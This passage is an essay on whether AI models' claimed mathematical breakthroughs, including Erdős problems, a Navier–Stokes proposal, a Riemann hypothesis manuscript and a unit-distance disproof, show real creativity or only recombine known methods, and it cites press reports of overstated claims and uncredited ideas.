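Some mathematical discoveries credited to AI were already known or allegedly used other people's ideas without credit. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reports that it had only found answers that were already online. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that mathematicians said two of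 the most exciting ones used other people's ideas without proper citation. In September, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Infobae reports that two mathematicians accused the company of using their data and ideas, which it denied.

Even a genuine solution may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, can be enough to solve a famously difficult problem. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. The manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. If that description is accurate, one of the most celebrated results in the release combines old ideas.

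Combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and human mathematicians do it often. A new combination can also be very hard to find. If combining two known methods was enough to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, generations of mathematicians could have done so and didn't.

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is even stronger evidence against the sceptics' view. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. A combination of old ideas that gives experts a new method is valuable to them, whether or not we call it creative.

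Astra's repeated solutions also suggest that it did more than follow one familiar approach. Bloom's first impression was that its six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to problem 126 also contained three, though he cautions that he needs time to form a proper opinion. The solution to problem 74 also contradicted what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected, so the model can't have reached it by repeating the prevailing view.

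The sceptics have a stronger case if they mean that no model has yet changed the rules of a field, as Schoenberg did in music. Solving a problem someone else posed rarely requires changing those rules. Better evidence would be a model producing a new concept or question that mathematicians then chose to spend years on. Some of OpenAI's 372 problems might qualify if the model did pose them, but the company has published the prompts for only ten of its proofs.
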